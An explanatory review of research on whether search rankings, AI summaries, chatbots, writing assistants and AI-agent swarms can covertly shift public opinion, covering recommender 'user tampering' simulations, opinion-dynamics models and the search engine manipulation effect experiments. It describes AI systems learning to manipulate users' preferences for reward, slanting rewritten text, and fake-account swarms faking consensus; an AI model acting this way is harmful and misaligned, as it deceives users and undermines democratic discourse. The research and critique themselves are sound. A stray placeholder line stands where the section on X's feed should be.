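# Whether AI systems can covertly influence news and public opinion through search engines and social platforms

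## How search engines, feeds and chatbots choose what people see

People can read only a tiny fraction of what is published online, so search engines, social media feeds and chatbots use software to select items for each person, put them in order and, increasingly, write a short text about them. The software that selects and orders the items is called a *ranking system*. Newspaper editors have always made similar choices, but every reader of a newspaper gets the same front page and can compare it with a rival's. A ranking system chooses separately for each person, and two neighbours can't easily compare what they were shown.

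*Covert influence* is influence whose source, purpose or existence is hidden from the people it affects. A labelled political advertisement influences people openly. A search engine would be exercising covert influence if it secretly moved all criticism of one candidate to the third page of results, even if every page it showed was accurate.

Many people now get their news through search engines, feeds and chatbots. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news habits in 48 countries and territories, with about 2,000 respondents in each. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that, for the first time, more respondents got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organisations' own websites and apps (51%). Ten per cent used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 16% of people under 35 did. There was no growth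 in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. The survey counted only standalone chatbots, but many people also read machine-written answers on ordinary search pages. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they come across news while they are there for something else.

In a poll that The Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran in late September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterms, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote and 10% to look up voter registration (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The 21% seems like quite a lot for a close race, although Pointer treats it as very few and it includes people who only planned to use AI.

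### From a query to a page of results

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google's *How search works* divides the process into three stages. In *crawling*, automated programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download them. In *indexing*, software analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups near-identical pages, picks one to represent each group and stores the result in a database called the index. In *serving*, the engine matches a query against the index and returns the pages that score best. Google does not crawl every page it discovers or index every page it crawls, and a page outside the index will almost never appear in search results.

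The scoring is harder to observe, and some of the best public detail comes from the antitrust case against Google. In its ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described a system built from "signals", which are measurements of a page or of how people behave towards it. Some are raw counts, such as how often people clicked a given page after a given query. Google also records how long people hover over a link, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Google combines raw signals in stages into a few "top-level" signals, including quality and popularity, which feed the final score. An important input to quality is PageRank, which rates a page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. Other signals come from deep-learning models, which find patterns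 in very large datasets that can't be written down as a rule. Google's own expert witness, the computer scientist James Allan, testified that he was not sure how many signals drew on user data.

The importance of each factor also depends on the query. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* explains that freshness counts for more in a search about current events than in a search for a definition, and that location and past searches can change the order. The page also states that political leanings do not influence Google's ranking and that its systems are not designed to analyse a page's viewpoint. Even if this is true, a system with no input for viewpoint can produce politically lopsided results if links, clicks or measured quality correlate with political leaning. Google cites studies by Stanford and *The Economist* that found no political bias, which are the right sort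 of evidence because they measure the search results themselves.

### Summaries and chatbots

An *AI summary* is a machine-written answer on a search results page. Google introduced its version, AI Overviews, in 2024. The search engine runs the search as usual, then passes the results to a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The model summarizes the results in a few sentences, which appear with links at the top of the page.

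Google's guide for website owners describes a step called "query fan-out," in which the model generates several related queries and fetches results for those too. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The answer therefore rests partly on searches that the reader never typed. On a question about immigration or a war, the choice of extra queries could decide which side's framing gets into the answer.

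A summary carries over any slant in the ranking and also reflects choices about which claims to repeat and how firmly to state them. Many readers may read no further than the summary. The District of Columbia court noted some evidence that features like AI Overviews reduce clicks on the ordinary results beneath them, while a page that an overview links to gets more clicks than it would as a plain result. These effects are limited for news, since the Reuters Institute reports that most searches for hard news still don't produce an AI Overview.

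A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini can answer from its model alone, using patterns learned in training. Increasingly, chatbots also run a search first and write their answers from the pages they find, which is called *grounding*. After the main training, developers use a second stage, *post-training*, to give the model the abilities and habits they want, and they could also use it to push a point of view. Chatbots and search engines now differ little in practice, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) lists search among the most common uses of chatbots. Of those who get news from chatbots, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original source. These answers are self-reported, and the true figure could well be lower.

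### How a feed scores posts

The simplest feed, a *chronological feed*, shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. In an *algorithmic feed*, a ranking system chooses and orders the posts. The social network X is a convenient example because it opens on an algorithmic feed, "For You", and has published much of the code behind it.

X_PLACEHOLDER

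## Theory: how a small slant can move many people

A ranking system scored on clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting what people will click, or by changing the people so that their clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second route *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that a system's own output changes the population it works on. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and the readers who stay are easier to please. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it, because the articles look ordinary to readers and the company sees only that its score is rising.

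### When it pays to change the audience

The strength of the incentive depends on how far into the future the training counts rewards. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a series of actions, so the system can learn to give up a click now to win more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed this in a very small simulation. A system recommends 30 articles to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward for every click. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that articles from the opposing side strengthen partisan users' preference for their own side, a simplified version of what some studies of social media have found.

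The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the series identifying which way a user leaned. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*.

Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article lowers the expected clicks on that recommendation by 0.3. With 15 recommendations still to go, the system gets more clicks overall if the article raises the chance of each later click by more than two percentage points. Training a system only on the next click doesn't reward this strategy, because later clicks aren't counted. But long-horizon training is becoming more common, and the same logic would apply to a language model trained on how audiences respond to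 its posts.

Training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy, even though tampering wasn't necessary for a good score. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever source had done best, scored about as well.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose testing for tampering by asking whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. Researchers can switch that effect off in a simulation and compare the results, but nobody can do this on a live platform.

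Short-horizon training weakens the incentive to influence users, but some influence remains. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared long-horizon and short-horizon training on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever is most convenient to like, given what they expect to see. The long-horizon system earned more engagement (7.49 against 5.71) and pulled most users into one narrow region of taste. The short-horizon system had the same kind of effect, but weaker. When scored by the tastes users started with, the short-horizon system's choices were worth 1.99 and the long-horizon system's −0.08, so users of the long-horizon system got no benefit by their original standards.

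The researchers reduced these shifts by penalising the long-horizon system for moving people away from their original tastes, and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement then fell by 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, but a company that depends on engagement probably wouldn't accept it.

A system trained only for short-term results can also end up being selected for its longer-term effects on users. Krueger and colleagues trained simulated news recommenders only to predict the next click, then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst fifth of the systems with copies of the best fifth. None of the systems was trained on the later effects of its output, but the outer loop favoured those whose earlier output had already made their users more predictable. Users' interests shifted faster and further as a result.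 A company that runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is arguably doing the same selection by hand. To prevent this effect, Krueger and colleagues tried rotating each system among different groups of users, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

These users were all simulated, and Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

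### How a two-point slant becomes eight

So far each user has been alone with the system, but people also influence one another. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, is a standard way to work out what follows. Each person has a starting opinion, expressed as a number on a scale. In every round, each person forms a new opinion by mixing that starting opinion with what others say:

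new opinion = (1 − L) × starting opinion + L × average of what others say

L is the weight that people put on others, between 0 and 1. The average can count some people more than others.

Now suppose that an AI tool rewrites every message so that it comes out *b* points more favourable to some policy. Take a 100-point scale, a slant of 2 points and L = 0.8, and start from opinions that had settled before the tool arrived. In the first round everyone hears messages that are 2 points higher than before, and moves by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. In the second round the messages are 3.6 points higher, because the writers have moved by 1.6 and the tool adds its 2 again. The total shift is now 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88 points. It keeps growing, by less each time, until it reaches the value S at which S = L(S + b). Solving for S gives

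S = Lb / (1 − L)

which is 8 points here. After ten rounds opinions have already moved by about 7. Anyone who compared a single message with its original would find a difference of only 2 points, which makes this kind of influence hard to notice.

The final shift depends heavily on L. At L = 0.5 it is 2 points, no bigger than the slant itself, and at L = 0.9 it is 18 points. Who is connected to whom doesn't affect the shift, as long as everyone has the same L and the tool touches every message.

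In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) added more realistic rewriting to this model. They first asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on contested topics while keeping the writer's meaning. The language models still nudged the texts in consistent directions, for instance towards gun control and against atheism.

In the mathematical version, the tool pulls every message towards a fixed "neutral point", the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The tool acts like an extra neighbour whom everybody hears and whose opinion never moves. Each rewrite keeps a share *m* of the distance between a message and the neutral point. If everyone has the same L and exerts the same total influence, the average opinion eventually shifts by L / (1 − Lm) times the effect of rewriting everyone's starting opinion once. With L = 0.8 and m = 0.9,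 this factor is about 2.9, compared with 4 in the simpler example, where the pull didn't weaken as people approached the tool's position.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower links, using rewriting patterns they had measured in Google's Gemma 3 model. In one set of runs, about 40% of users started out in favour of abortion. Average opinion stayed against it without the rewriting tool, but moved in favour as more users adopted the tool. When 60% of users had it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average slant of a single rewrite. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the tool favoured the smaller side.

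That figure is the maximum across many settings, and 60% is a large share of people to have using one tool on one topic. LinkedIn has since dropped its tool for improving posts, which it had offered for more than two years. The researchers used a real network but drew the opinions at random, whereas friends on real networks tend to agree.

The slant could arise by accident in training, or a platform's owner could choose it. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the instructions behind X's "Explain this post" button, which uses the chatbot Grok. Its explanations of posts about abortion leaned pro-life, and they traced this to one line in the instructions that calls for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". This shows that a platform can create a slant with one sentence, but it doesn't show that anyone at X intended this slant.

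### Simulated swarms of fake accounts

Outsiders can't rewrite other people's messages, but they can post their own through fake accounts. Filippo Menczer's group at Indiana University has spent years simulating this. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) models a community of about 10,000 Twitter accounts whose users post messages or reshare them from their feeds. Users are more likely to reshare a message if it is appealing, recent and already popular among the accounts they follow. The fake accounts post only messages of zero quality. The researchers measure the average quality of the messages real users see, as a percentage of the average with no fake accounts.

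| Tactic of the fake accounts | Quality that remains |
|---|---|
| Infiltration: each real user has a 10% chance of following each fake account | Less than 50% |
| Flooding: fake content gets 32 times the exposure of real content | Less than 70% |
| Deception: every fake message has the highest possible appeal | About 70% |
| Infiltration with either flooding or deception | 40% |
| All three | 30% |

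Infiltration did the most damage because a fake account can reach people only through its followers. Each new follower puts the account's posts in one more feed, and reshares carry them to people who follow no fake accounts. Flooding and deception increase a fake account's influence through the followers it already has. In the runs that tested these two tactics without heavy infiltration, each real user had only a 1% chance of following any given fake account.

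*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) describes an earlier version of the model. Once infiltration passed about 1%, fake accounts in that version did more harm by spreading their effort widely than by targeting influential users. Targeting filled popular users' feeds with junk until they couldn't get much worse, while many ordinary users' feeds stayed fairly clean.

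The model does not account for how hard each tactic is to carry out, though. Getting a tenth of a community to follow each of many fake accounts may be far harder than posting 32 times as much. In a 2026 Salon article, Menczer argues that AI makes infiltration easier because it can chat about the latest game with a sports fan and about current events with a news junkie. He attributes the power of infiltration to *social proof*, people's tendency to believe what everyone around them seems to be saying. The simulation includes only a limited form of this, in which messages get more reshares when more of a user's friends have shared them. It measures what people see and has no variable for what they believe.

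Menczer also co-wrote *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a warning in the journal *Science* with 22 authors. It describes swarms of AI agents, which are AI models that can operate software and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The agents in a swarm would keep lasting identities, push a shared goal in different voices and adapt to the reactions they get. The paper warns above all of "synthetic consensus", in which many seemingly independent accounts make a view look far more popular than it is. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this amounts to adding false entries to "what others say".

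In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward coordinated posting. Menczer writes that such tactics are already in use. The *Science* paper also cites a precedent. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this result as a sign of how limited human-run campaigns were, and expect AI to remove some of those limits. The result fits equally well with the idea that posts from strangers rarely change anyone's mind.

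### What the models leave out

Nobody knows the value of L for people on X or Facebook. Tsirtsis and colleagues set it at about 0.7 on average in some of their main runs. They cite experiments with human subjects that support the general form of the model, but a weight measured in one discussion may not hold in a feed full of strangers. If L is 0.5 rather than 0.8, the 8-point shift in the example shrinks to 2.

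Competing messages matter as much. If only a quarter of what people hear from others passes through the tool, the average slant is half a point, and the final shift is again 2. If half the messages pass through one tool and half through another that leans equally far the opposite way, the slants roughly cancel. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different developers mostly leaned in similar directions, so their slants may not cancel in practice.

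People can also discount what they read. If everyone knew that the tool added 2 points and subtracted them, the slant would have no effect. Readers can't correct for a slant they don't know about, which is the strongest reason to care whether the influence is covert.

A model's fit to past data is only weak evidence for the model. Lou and colleagues could reproduce data in which false news spreads as widely as true news, and also data in which it spreads more widely, by changing how many people follow fake accounts and how appealing fake posts are. Menczer and other researchers had tried to explain the first pattern without fake accounts in an earlier paper, which they retracted after finding an error in the analysis.

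Larger simulations have the same gap. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and tracked each message from the account that posted it to the simulated readers who saw it. An AI model then rated the message, and a rule the researchers had set in advance determined how far each reader's opinion moved. The size of the effect therefore depends on that rule, and Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

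## Experiments on biased search results and AI summaries

Experiments can measure how far a slanted page moves its readers, whereas simulations have to assume it. Researchers show different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups and then compare the groups' opinions. The best-known experiments of this kind found that people who know little about two candidates tend to move towards the one that the top search results favour. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his co-author Ronald Robertson named this the *search engine manipulation effect* in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in *America's Digital Shield* as part of his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The paper's headline claim is that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", a figure that people often misread.

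### Five experiments with a mock search engine

Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 people in all. The first three took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. These experiments used the 2010 Australian election because Americans were unlikely to have views on the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Participants read a short biography of each candidate, rated both candidates and said how they would vote. They then had up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real search results on five pages. Afterwards they rated the candidates and said how they would vote again.

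Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In the first experiment, before searching, 31 of the 68 people in the two biased groups supported the candidate their results would favour, and 46 did afterwards. A quarter of the 68 noticed the slant.

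To hide the slant, Epstein and Robertson moved one opposing result up the first page. When that result was in fourth place, 15% of participants noticed the slant, and when it was in third place none did, but votes still shifted. The fourth experiment repeated the third-place version with 2,100 Americans recruited online, and 8.6% of those who saw biased results noticed the bias.

These figures probably understate how many people noticed the bias, as Epstein and Robertson acknowledge. They counted a participant as aware only if that person reported that something about the results had "bothered" them and then used a word such as "biased" or "slanted" to explain why. They did not ask about bias directly because a leading question can produce false reports.

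The biased search results worked mainly by lowering participants' opinion of the other candidate. In the online experiment, people who saw pro-Gillard results lowered their overall impression of Abbott from 7.4 to 4.6 out of 10, while their impression of Gillard slipped from 7.1 to 6.9. The pro-Abbott results had the same kind of effect on impressions of Gillard. The biographies had made both candidates look good, and the top results were probably the first criticism of either that most participants had read. Voters in a real campaign have usually already heard plenty of criticism of the candidates.

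### What "vote manipulation power" measures

Epstein and Robertson report their results as *vote manipulation power*, or VMP. Let *x* be the number of people in the biased groups who supported the candidate favoured by their own results before searching, and *x′* the number who did so afterwards. Then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

In the online experiment, each group had 700 people. Before searching, 317 people in the pro-Gillard group supported Gillard and 384 in the pro-Abbott group supported Abbott, so *x* was 701. Afterwards the numbers were 489 and 472, so *x′* was 961. The VMP, which measures the percentage growth in a candidate's support, was 260 / 701, or 37.1%. But the two groups contained 1,400 people, so the net share who moved to the favoured candidate was only about 19%. When a candidate starts with about half the votes, the VMP is roughly twice the net share of people who moved.

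| Experiment | VMP | Net share of people shown biased results who moved to the favoured candidate |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no opposing result near the top | 48.4% | 22% |
| San Diego, opposing result in fourth place | 63.3% | 28% |
| San Diego, opposing result in third place | 36.7% | 16% |
| US online, opposing result in third place | 37.1% | 19% |
| India, 2014 election | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The VMP calculation also leaves out the control group. In the online experiment, support for Gillard rose by six percentage points even among people who saw balanced results. Compared with that group, the pro-Gillard ranking raised support for Gillard by 18 points and the pro-Abbott ranking raised support for Abbott by 19. The effect is therefore still present, but about half the size that the VMP suggests. The San Diego results are much noisier. In one of those experiments, the control group swung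 towards Gillard by eight votes out of 34.

Epstein and Robertson at one point misdescribe their own measure as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. A 2025 paper from Epstein's group, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, repeats the mistake when it says the 2015 experiments shifted the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. The 80% is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the US online experiment, the highest of many overlapping groups. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that anyone who checks enough small groups will find an extreme result by chance.

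### Voters who already know the candidates

Participants in Epstein and Robertson's first four experiments had no stake in the election and barely knew who was running. To address this, the researchers ran a fifth experiment during India's 2014 general election. They recruited 2,150 undecided, English-speaking voters who had not yet voted, and showed them search results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. Participants rated their familiarity with the three at about 8 out of 10, compared with less than 2 for the Australian candidates in the earlier experiments.

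The VMP fell to 10.6%. A net 77 of the 2,150 people moved to the candidate their results favoured. Zweig puts the effect at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. She also shows that VMP becomes hard to interpret with three candidates because it can exceed 100%. The experiment had no control group this time, so nobody knows how votes would have moved after a balanced search.

Familiarity may explain only part of the drop. Epstein and Robertson say they had a limited understanding of Indian politics when they chose the pages. When they adjusted the rankings on a local consultant's advice, the VMP rose from 9.5% to 12.3%, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

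They also calculated a VMP of 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They reasoned that a search engine could identify voters who react badly to a slant and show them something else. But they chose whom to exclude after seeing how people had reacted, and removing everyone who moved the wrong way would raise the result of almost any experiment. The 10.6% is the better estimate, and the only one of the five results that comes from voters during a real campaign.

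### From a shift in votes to a winning margin

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

Here *i* is the share of voters with internet access and *u* is the share of those online voters who are undecided. In the paper's example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the VMP is 25%, so W is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%. Nearly a quarter of national elections have margins below 3%, according to the paper.

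Zweig rejects the formula because VMP adds the shifts towards both candidates. She is right that VMP isn't the share of voters who can be swayed, but the formula still works with two evenly matched candidates. Half the undecided voters start on the favoured side, so the number who switch is half the VMP times the number of undecided voters. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it, so the total change in the margin is VMP times the number of undecided voters.

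With three evenly matched candidates, only a third of the undecided voters start out supporting the favoured candidate. Each voter who switches to that candidate widens the lead over either rival by only one and a half votes on average, because the losses are split between the two rivals. W is then half of i × u × VMP. The paper gives three quarters of i × u × VMP because its derivation keeps the starting share of one half from the two-candidate case.

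The bigger problem is that the formula assumes every undecided voter with internet access will look up the candidates and see the slanted results. If only half of them do, and the VMP is the 10.6% from India, W is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.106, or about 0.4%. In a two-candidate race with 10 million votes, the margin at risk falls from 200,000 votes to about 42,000. The one-half figure is a guess, but even 0.4% is larger than the 0.24% winning margin that Epstein and Robertson give for the Australian election.

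Epstein has since made far larger claims, telling the Senate subcommittee that, without monitoring, Google alone could shift between 6.4 million and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. The 2% margin in the original example would have been about 3 million of the roughly 155 million votes cast in that election. Any such estimate also depends on whether real search results are slanted, which these experiments can't show.

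All five experiments measured opinions straight after a single search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might be temporary. Changes of attitude in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. If half the effect wore off before election day, the 0.4% would become 0.2%. They reply that a real slant would reach voters repeatedly over weeks or months. A 2025 paper from Epstein's group, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can produce increasingly large shifts. The point about repetition is fair, but voters also see advertisements, news and friends' posts that favour the other side. Epstein and Robertson argue that a candidate can't answer a biased ranking on a search engine that dominates the market, but the candidate can still answer criticisms in the results on television or in the press.

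An unintended slant could also reinforce itself. Higher rankings can win a candidate more supporters, who may make the candidate's pages more popular and so raise their rankings further. Epstein and Robertson call this a "digital bandwagon effect" and built a mathematical model of it, which they describe as highly conjectural.

### Warning labels

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and tested whether warnings would reduce the effect. The candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband, rivals in the 2015 British election, and most participants were Americans recruited online. Without a warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. Of the 800 people who saw slanted results, 182 moved towards the favoured candidate, 29 moved away and 589 didn't change their vote.

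A banner stating which candidate the results favoured cut the VMP to 22.1%. Adding a label to each result, showing whom it favoured, cut it to 13.8%. People who saw these labels spent more time on lower results, especially from the 16th onwards, where the pages began to favour the other candidate. Only alternating between results for the two sides, which removes the slant, prevented the effect completely.

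The warnings also give some idea of how many people the awareness test misses. Only 21.5% of participants counted as aware of the bias when a banner on the page announced it, compared with 8.1% when there was no banner. Some people may have missed the banner, but others must have read it and not mentioned it. So some participants in San Diego may have noticed the bias even though none counted as aware of it.

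Noticing the slant didn't protect participants who had no warning. Those who noticed it had a VMP of 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for the rest. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people treat the slant as a kind of social proof, reasoning that a candidate must be good if even the search results favour them. Among participants who saw the warning banner, those who noticed the slant were influenced slightly less than those who didn't. At least in this setting, a slant that the search engine announces still has some influence, but less than a secret one.

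Epstein and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound. They used the most one-sided pages they had collected, one fixed query, and candidates about whom participants were unlikely to have strong opinions. A real search engine's operator who wanted to hide a slant would probably have to use milder material. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, also from Epstein's group, reports shifts in opinion on non-political topics among people who were undecided.

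### Order or exposure

The top results could persuade people because of their position, or because they are the ones people read. Epstein favours the first explanation. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer usually comes first, so people learn to trust whatever is at the top.

He and two colleagues tested this with 551 US voters. Before the political search, everyone looked up five simple facts. One group always found the correct answer in the first result, and the other never found it in the first two. Among people who got all five answers right, voting preferences then shifted by 34.6% in the first group and 17.1% in the second.

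This fits the theory, but the comparison has a flaw. In the second group, people had to look further down the list to get all five answers right. Excluding everyone who failed may have left a group of unusually careful searchers, who would have been harder to sway anyway.

Tim Draws and colleagues tested the effect of ranking order in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021). They gave people with mild opinions on debated topics sets of search results that were balanced overall, and varied how strongly the ranking favoured one side. The ranking made no detectable difference to how far attitudes changed. In an unplanned analysis, people tended to move towards the majority view among the results they had looked at. Epstein and his colleagues list this study as a replication of their effect, although its main result does not seem to support that.

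The two sets of findings are consistent if order matters mainly because it affects what people read. In the 2017 experiment, a reader had to reach the third page of results to find anything in favour of the other candidate. Both sides are easy to see in a shorter list. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adopted Draws's ranking method and used lists of only ten results, five for each side. The warning labels also support this explanation, since they led people to look further down the list and the effect shrank. If the explanation is right, a search engine could produce most of the effect by keeping one side off the first page, and the exact order within that page would matter much less.

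### One-sided AI summaries

An AI summary gives its writer even more control over what people read, because it can leave out one side. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested one-sided summaries on 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most pages also had a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle. An AI model had written it from the same 12 results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw the results without a summary.

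The summaries shifted attitudes even though they added no new information and the opposing evidence was on the same page, which answers part of the objection about missing rival sources. On a six-point scale, summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than in the control group, and summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, and a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 60th percentile. Whoever chooses between the two summaries can move average attitudes by nearly 0.8 points.

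Effects on what people would do or support were weaker and depended on the direction:

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.21 |
| Views on restricting it | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

*Shift towards the summary's position compared with no summary, in standard deviations.*

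Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in strength between summaries that warned of harm and summaries that listed benefits, so the apparent asymmetry could be chance. If it is real, a slant towards alarm is more effective than a slant towards reassurance. The reason may be that a warning about harm is enough to make someone support a restriction, whereas a list of benefits gives them little reason to oppose one.

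A summary's placement mattered less than its presence. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes further than summaries in the middle, by 0.10 of a standard deviation for benefits and 0.17 for harms, but only the difference for harms was clear on its own. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. Moving a summary down the page would do little to protect readers from any slant in it.

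Participants couldn't click on anything, and half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes. Someone with a real decision to make might open a few of the links, but the experiment may be quite realistic for people who read only the summary. Xu and colleagues measured attitudes only immediately afterward, so nobody knows whether the effect of a quarter of a standard deviation lasted until the next day.

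An earlier experiment from Epstein's group, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), suggests that a direct answer partly replaces reading. It compared biased search results with and without an answer box. The VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but people with the box opened 21% fewer results. A slanted answer may therefore do more harm above balanced results, because readers are less likely to open the pages that would correct it.

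The most recent experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), was about politics rather than health. It used ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference, as its topic because many people know little about it. Participants searched with an AI tool that gave them information either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. No participants received balanced information, so the experiment measures the difference between the two slants but can't show how far either one shifted attitudes compared with a balanced answer.

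The two experiments on AI had conflicting results on trust. Xu and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade. In the ranked-choice experiment, people who already trusted AI were harder to persuade, while those who thought of machines as naturally objective were easier. "Trust in AI" may cover several things, such as long experience with a tool and blind faith in computers.

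The evidence on prior knowledge is more consistent. People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting resisted both the slant and the flattery. In the health experiment, summaries of benefits were more persuasive to people who knew less about the topic, although summaries of harms showed no such pattern for attitudes. Wang and colleagues combined slanted search pages and AI overviews with AI-generated podcasts, and found that attitudes changed more on questions such as whether obesity is a disease than on abortion, guns and immigration. A hidden slant is therefore likely to influence opinion more on an obscure ballot measure or a little-known local candidate than on a presidential race.

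## Experiments on chatbots and writing assistants with a slant

Xu and colleagues found that one-sided AI summaries can shift attitudes, but people reading a summary know that the words aren't their own. This is less clear with autocomplete, because its suggestions become part of the user's text. In an early experiment, the information scientist Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

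*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports a larger test, made up of two experiments with 2,582 people. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all favouring testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

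People with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. That comparison is less reliable because these people weren't randomly assigned to refuse the suggestions. But people who refuse every pro-testing suggestion are probably more opposed to testing than average, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

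In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion moved. Opinions again shifted towards the position the AI's suggestions supported, while those of the control group did not change. Some participants were warned about the bias before they wrote and others were told straight afterwards, but neither made any difference. Most people who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most of them firmly denied that it had influenced them.

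### Believing what you have written

Older psychology research found that changing what people write about an issue can change what they think about it. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons. People may bring their opinion into line with their essay to relieve the discomfort of the mismatch, which psychologists call *cognitive dissonance*. They may work out what they believe from what they wrote. Or writing the essay may leave one side's arguments fresh in their minds. If the last explanation is right, the shift should fade as people forget the arguments, but the experiments measured only short-term effects.

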